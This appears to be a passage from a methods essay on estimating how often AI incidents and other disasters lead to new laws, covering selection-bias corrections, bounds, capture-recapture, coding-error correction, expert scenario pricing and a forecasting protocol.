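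It is hard to tell which incident prompted any of these proposals. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Both the Hugging Face and the Medicare breaches fit that description, but that doesn't show that either one prompted the bill. An analyst who credited the bill to all 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October would get a response rate of 100%, while one who credited it to a single case would get 5%.

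The same difficulty arises with laws already in force. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It followed episodes in which teenagers in Texas and New Jersey made fake nude images of classmates, and another in which such images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. Three episodes and one law give a response rate of 3 out of 3 if each episode gets full credit, and 1 out of 3 if they share it. The first figure is the share of episodes that a law followed. The second is the number of laws per episode, which is the safer one to use when predicting how many laws a series of incidents will produce. (None of these episodes met the severity condition in the sampling rule, so the sample misses this law altogether.)

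Other AI laws had no single trigger. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, after several years of work. California's 2025 law on transparency at frontier AI companies followed a vetoed bill and an expert report requested by the governor, rather than an accident. These laws count toward the background rate, q.

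If the deadline were two years instead of one, the EU law would count as a response to the Belgian death, and the South Korean law would count as a response to the factory accident. This would raise r for nationwide laws from 0 out of 6 to 2 out of 6, even though neither incident caused the law that followed it.

### Small incidents and large disasters

Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns damage of more than $1 trillion. That is 40,000 times the loss in the Hong Kong fraud, the most expensive incident in the sample. Governments would very probably do something after damage on that scale, but the sample can't show how much more likely they would be to pass an effective law than after a fraud or a single death.

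Among the six incidents that are old enough to code, the severity of harm doesn't predict the response. The robocall injured nobody, yet it led to a federal ruling within three weeks, while the death in Belgium led to no known official action. The robocall came two days before a primary, and a regulator could extend an existing law to cloned voices. The timing and the existing law may explain the different responses better than the amount of harm does, but two cases are too few to tell.

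## Correcting a biased list of cases, with a worked estimate

A forecaster with a biased list of disasters can sometimes correct the response rate, r, without compiling a better list. Each correction needs information that the list does not contain, such as how many disasters are missing from it. If the forecaster has to guess that information, the corrected rate is also a guess.

In an invented example, a forecaster remembers 12 disasters, 8 of which led to a new safety law within five years. The response rate on this list is 8 out of 12, or 67%.

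### Dividing by the selection ratio

Selection multiplies the odds of a response by the selection ratio, s, so the forecaster can undo it by dividing:

true odds = listed odds / s

Eight responses and four non-responses give odds of 2 to 1. If s is 9, the true odds are 2 to 9, and r is 2 out of 11, or 18%. Suppose also that q, the share of similar governments that pass such a law in any five years without a disaster, is 10%. The attribution formula, (r − q) / (1 − q), then gives a rate of about 9% attributable to the disasters.

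| Selection ratio (s) | Corrected response rate | Attributable to disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 63% |
| 3 | 40% | 33% |
| 9 | 18% | 9% |
| 18 | 10% | 0% |
| 30 | 6% | Below zero |

Every row starts from the same 12 disasters, so the choice of s determines the answer. A result below zero would mean that disasters prevent laws. That can happen, but a forecaster who gets such a result should first suspect that s or q is wrong. The background rate, q, matters more as r approaches it. With s at 9, raising q from 5% to 15% would lower the rate attributable to disasters from 14% to 4%.

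Nobody appears to have measured s for disasters, but economists have measured it for a similar problem. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, estimated how much likelier journals are to publish a statistically significant result than an insignificant one. They used projects that had repeated published experiments in economics and psychology. Without selection, an original study and an identical repeat would be interchangeable, so cases where only the original was significant would be about as common as cases where only the repeat was. If there were 60 of the first kind and two of the second, the estimate would be 30. Andrews and Kasy's estimate was over 30 for these experiments and about 3 for studies of whether minimum wages reduce employment, where they had no repeats and used a different method.

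These figures show that s can differ by a factor of ten between two literatures, though they don't apply to disasters. In the example, raising s from 3 to 30 lowers r from 40% to 6%.

A forecaster could measure s in a field that has a complete register of disasters and use it in fields that don't. For example, they could ask policy experts to list major Swiss floods from memory. If the experts named all three floods that shifted policy and two of the ten that didn't, s would be 100% / 20% = 5. To use that value for chemical spills, the forecaster would have to assume that s is the same for spills as for floods.

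### Bounds when some outcomes are unknown

The economist Charles Manski developed a method that avoids guessing s. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, first asks what the data show with no assumptions about the missing cases. Suppose there were N disasters, and the forecaster knows the outcomes of n of them, k of which led to a law. The extremes are that none of the others did or that all of them did:

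lowest possible r = k / N

highest possible r = (k + N − n) / N

If an official register lists 44 disasters, including the 12 remembered ones, the outcomes of the other 32 are unknown. The response rate is then between 8 out of 44 (18%) and 40 out of 44 (91%). This range is wide, but it must contain the true rate if the register is complete and the coding is right.

The lower bound is 18%, the same as the estimate for a selection ratio of 9. If no forgotten disaster led to a law, the forecaster has remembered all eight that did and four of the 36 that did not, which makes s equal to 9. With 44 disasters in total, s can't be higher, which rules out the last two rows of the table.

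Assumptions narrow the range, but Manski warns that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. One fairly mild assumption is that forgotten disasters were no more likely than remembered ones to lead to a law. This lowers the upper bound from 91% to 67%.

Looking up some of the missing outcomes is better still, and more useful than arguing about the right value of s. Suppose the forecaster picks ten of the 32 at random and finds that one led to a law. The best estimate is that about three of the 32 led to laws, which puts r at 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 45%.

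The same problem arose early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Many infected people were never tested, so the reported number of infections was too low and the share that were fatal looked too high. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, combined test data with assumptions about untested people and found that Italy's fatality rate was substantially lower than reported. Mild infections were missing from the reported count much as forgotten disasters are missing from a list of famous ones.

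### Estimating the number of missing events

If no register is complete, a forecaster can estimate the total from two incomplete lists. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. If half do, the first catch was probably about half of the population. As the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* explains, setting the two proportions equal gives the total:

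total = first list × second list / number on both

Suppose a newspaper archive contains 33 disasters, an insurer's records contain 20, and 15 are in both. The estimated total is 33 × 20 / 15, or 44. The two lists together contain 38 different disasters, so about six are missing from both.

The formula works only if being on one list doesn't affect a disaster's chance of being on the other. That is doubtful here, because insurers read newspapers and large disasters are more likely to appear on both lists. Either effect increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If being in the archive triples a disaster's odds of being in the insurer's records, the estimated number of missing disasters rises from six to 18, and the estimated total rises to 56. The lowest possible r then falls from 18% to 14%.

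An analyst can't tell from the lists alone which total is right. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, point out that models can fit the observed lists equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. They recommend giving no estimate if the analyst can't justify an assumption about how the missing cases relate to the recorded ones.

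Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, applied a more elaborate version of this method to deadly incidents at sea. A database run by the UN's migration agency recorded 1,562 of them from 2014 to 2025. Zens and Sigman sorted the database's sources into separate lists for international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Their model allows the lists to depend on each other and larger incidents to be more likely to appear. They estimate that the true number of incidents was between 2,200 and 2,591, so the database contains 60% to 71% of them. It contains a larger share of the deaths, 66% to 85%, because the missing incidents tend to be small.

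However, all four lists come from one team's notes. If the team sometimes stopped looking for press reports once it had a UN report, the lists would overlap too little, which would tend to make the estimate too high.

Matching the AI Incident Database against the OECD's monitor would be harder. Their definitions differ, and the monitor sometimes records a story about a general pattern as a single incident, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes. Both also rely on press coverage, so the overlap would probably be too large and the estimated total too low.

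This matters less for r than for measuring harm. A potential focusing event has to be public, so incidents that no outlet reported don't belong in the denominator. The missing events to add are those that made the news only briefly or locally.

### Samples chosen by outcome

Researchers sometimes select on the outcome deliberately and then correct for it. Wars are rare, so a random sample of country pairs would contain almost none. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes a dataset in which only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly observations of country pairs were at war. It recommends studying all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then correcting the result. This can save about 99% of the variable cost of collecting data.

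Their correction divides the odds by

((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ))

where τ is the share of cases with the outcome in the whole population and ȳ is the share in the sample. This expression is the selection ratio, s. To calculate it, a researcher has to know τ, which for a forecaster is the response rate itself. The method therefore can't turn 12 remembered disasters into an estimate of r.

Oversampling disasters that led to a law is useful when the forecaster knows r, the overall share that did, but wants to know how that share varies with something else, such as whether a bill was already waiting. Suppose a quick check of 1,000 disasters shows that 100 led to a law. Finding out whether a bill was waiting takes a day per disaster, so the forecaster checks all 100 that led to a law and a random 200 of the other 900. A disaster that led to a law is then 4.5 times as likely to be checked as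 one that didn't, so s is 4.5.

| | Law followed | No law followed | Rate in the sample | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill waiting | 60 | 40 | 60% | 25% |
| No bill waiting | 40 | 160 | 20% | 5% |

The forecaster has saved 700 days of work and learned that a waiting bill raises the response rate from about 5% to 25%.

For each outcome, the sample has to include either all the cases or a random selection of them. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients are also people who sought care and found the right specialist, so the two groups differ in more than cancer. A forecaster would make the same mistake by taking disasters that led to laws from legislative histories and the others from a newspaper archive. The histories would be more likely than the newspapers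 to mention a bill that was already pending, so having such a bill would seem to matter more than it did.

The method also needs enough cases of the rarer outcome, and three Swiss paradigm shifts are far too few. The sociologist Paul Allison explains in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (2012) that 20 events in a sample of 1,000 are a problem, while 200 in 10,000 may be fine, even though the outcome is equally rare in both.

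### Correcting for coding error

Coders make mistakes, and a forecaster who knows how often can work back to the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical tests:

true rate = (coded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of responses that the coder marks correctly, and specificity is the share of non-responses marked correctly. If sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 80%, a coded rate of 27% gives a corrected estimate of (0.27 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70, or 10%.

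In the example of 12 disasters, the forecaster should correct for coding before correcting for selection, because the coding errors happened after the disasters were on the list. With 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the coding correction leaves the 67% unchanged, because the missed responses and false positives happen to cancel. Dividing the odds by 9 then gives 18%, as before. If the forecaster corrected for selection first, they would put 18% into the coding formula and get −3%, which is impossible.

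*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, shows how uncertain the correction can be. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 10%. Most of this uncertainty arose because researchers had checked the test's specificity on only 32 people without HIV. A forecaster who checks the coding of 32 disasters can expect a similar problem.

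The error rates also have to come from comparable cases. Coders who do well on summaries of gun laws may do much worse when judging whether a government reacted to a chemical spill.

### Uncertainty from small samples

A short list leaves r uncertain even if it is unbiased. For example, thirteen large Swiss floods led to three paradigm shifts, a rate of 23%. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of r seemed before the count, and updates it with the data. If the prior is uniform, meaning that every value from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, then observing k responses in n events gives a beta distribution for r with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1 (a rule listed with Ausvet's online epidemiology calculators).

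For the floods, the parameters are 4 and 11. The average is 4/15, or 27%, and there is a 95% probability that r lies between 8% and 51%. The average is higher than the observed 23% because the uniform prior adds one response and one non-response. A forecaster who initially put r at about 10%, with as much confidence as ten past events would justify, would end at 17%.

For the 12 remembered disasters, the same method gives an interval from 39% to 86%. Dividing the odds at each end by 9 changes this to 7% to 41%. If s could be anything from 3 to 30, the range becomes 2% to 67%. More remembered cases would narrow the first interval but would not reduce the uncertainty about s.

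### From the response rate to the remaining risk

In the remaining-risk formula, initial risk × (1 − r × e), an initial risk of 10% and responses that halve it (e = 0.5) leave about 6.7% at the uncorrected rate of 67%. The corrected 9% gives 9.5%. The first figure credits a disaster with removing 3.3 percentage points of risk and the second with less than half a point. (The 9.5% ignores laws that were coming anyway. Including them means using 18%, which gives 9.1%.)

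Forecasters may expect several warning events and hope that at least one will change policy. If each of five events independently has a 10% chance of changing policy, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

The events are unlikely to be independent, however, because the same government, lobbyists and public will react to all of them. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0%, because opponents can block any law, or 20%. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one response in five events is half of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 34%. With 20 events, the chance is 49%, compared with 88% if the events were independent, and it can't exceed 50% however many events there are.

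Each event without a response is also evidence that the government is the kind that never responds. After four such events, the chance that the fifth will change policy falls from 10% to about 6%. If experience accumulates, as some research cited by DeLeo and colleagues suggests, the chance rises instead. If it starts at 10% and rises by five points after each failure, the chance that at least one of five events leads to a response is 68%. A forecaster should therefore calculate the chance for several plausible patterns instead of raising a single average to the fifth power.

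### Expert judgement and scenario pricing

A forecaster could also ask experts. In structured expert judgement, several specialists follow a fixed procedure and give their probabilities separately. The organiser often tests them on questions with known answers and gives more weight to the estimates of those who do well.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard who studies regulation, has proposed something similar for the cost of AI disasters. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) takes as its model a US Treasury programme for terrorism insurance. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. For another scenario, an attack on nuclear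 power plants, the estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and the programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind the proposal. One group would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The scenarios can include events unlike any on a list of past disasters. They are meant to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened.

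Scenario pricing estimates losses, not what governments do afterwards. To adapt it, an organiser could describe an AI disaster and ask legislative staff, lobbyists and political scientists how likely a particular law would be to pass within a year. A detailed scenario would help because it would specify conditions that are lost in an average over past disasters, such as who controls the legislature and whether a bill is already waiting.

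These experts would have less relevant practice than insurers, who estimate losses for a living and lose money when they are wrong. According to EconoFact, even insurers are often unsure about large AI losses because they lack reliable incident data. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that nobody can check an estimate for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. It models the resulting errors as random, so they average out. Errors about policy responses may not average out, because the experts probably remember the same famous disasters. Averaging estimates from 20 experts who all think of Three Mile Island and forget the same obscure accidents would reproduce the selection bias.

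An organiser could test for this by describing real but obscure past disasters to the experts, with names and dates removed, and asking how likely it is that a law followed each one. If their answers average 60% and the true rate is 20%, their forecasts for AI should be discounted heavily. If the experts pass, the forecaster could add their estimate to the historical count. For example, if they put r at 40% and the forecaster gives that estimate the weight of ten events, it counts as four responses in ten. Adding the three responses to 13 floods gives 7 out of 23, or about 30%.

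### A protocol for forecasters

A forecaster who wants a response rate for AI disasters could follow these steps:

1. Write down which events count, which government's actions count, what a response is and how long the government has to act. Do this before looking up any outcomes, and publish the rules with a date.
2. Compile the events from records of harm, using at least two sources. If outcomes are missing, look up a random sample of them.
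3. Have two people code every event separately, with the same sources and the same time for each. They should not know what the forecast is for or which answer the forecaster expects. Check a sample closely to estimate their error rates.
4. Correct for coding error first and for selection second, then separate out the background rate. If s is a guess, show the result for several values.
5. Repeat the count for several reference classes chosen in advance, and report the full range with an interval for each class.
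6. Ask experts about a detailed scenario, without showing them the historical rate, and report their answer separately before combining the two.
7. Put the highest and lowest rates into the remaining-risk formula, with more than one value of e.

Suppose the reference classes give response rates (r) from 8% to 35%, and the initial risk is 10%. If responses halve the risk, the remaining risk is between 8.3% and 9.6%, so even a fourfold disagreement about r changes it by little more than one percentage point. If responses remove 90% of the risk, the range is 6.9% to 9.3%. At the higher response rate, research on whether laws remove half of the risk or nearly all of it would help about as much as settling the disagreement about r.
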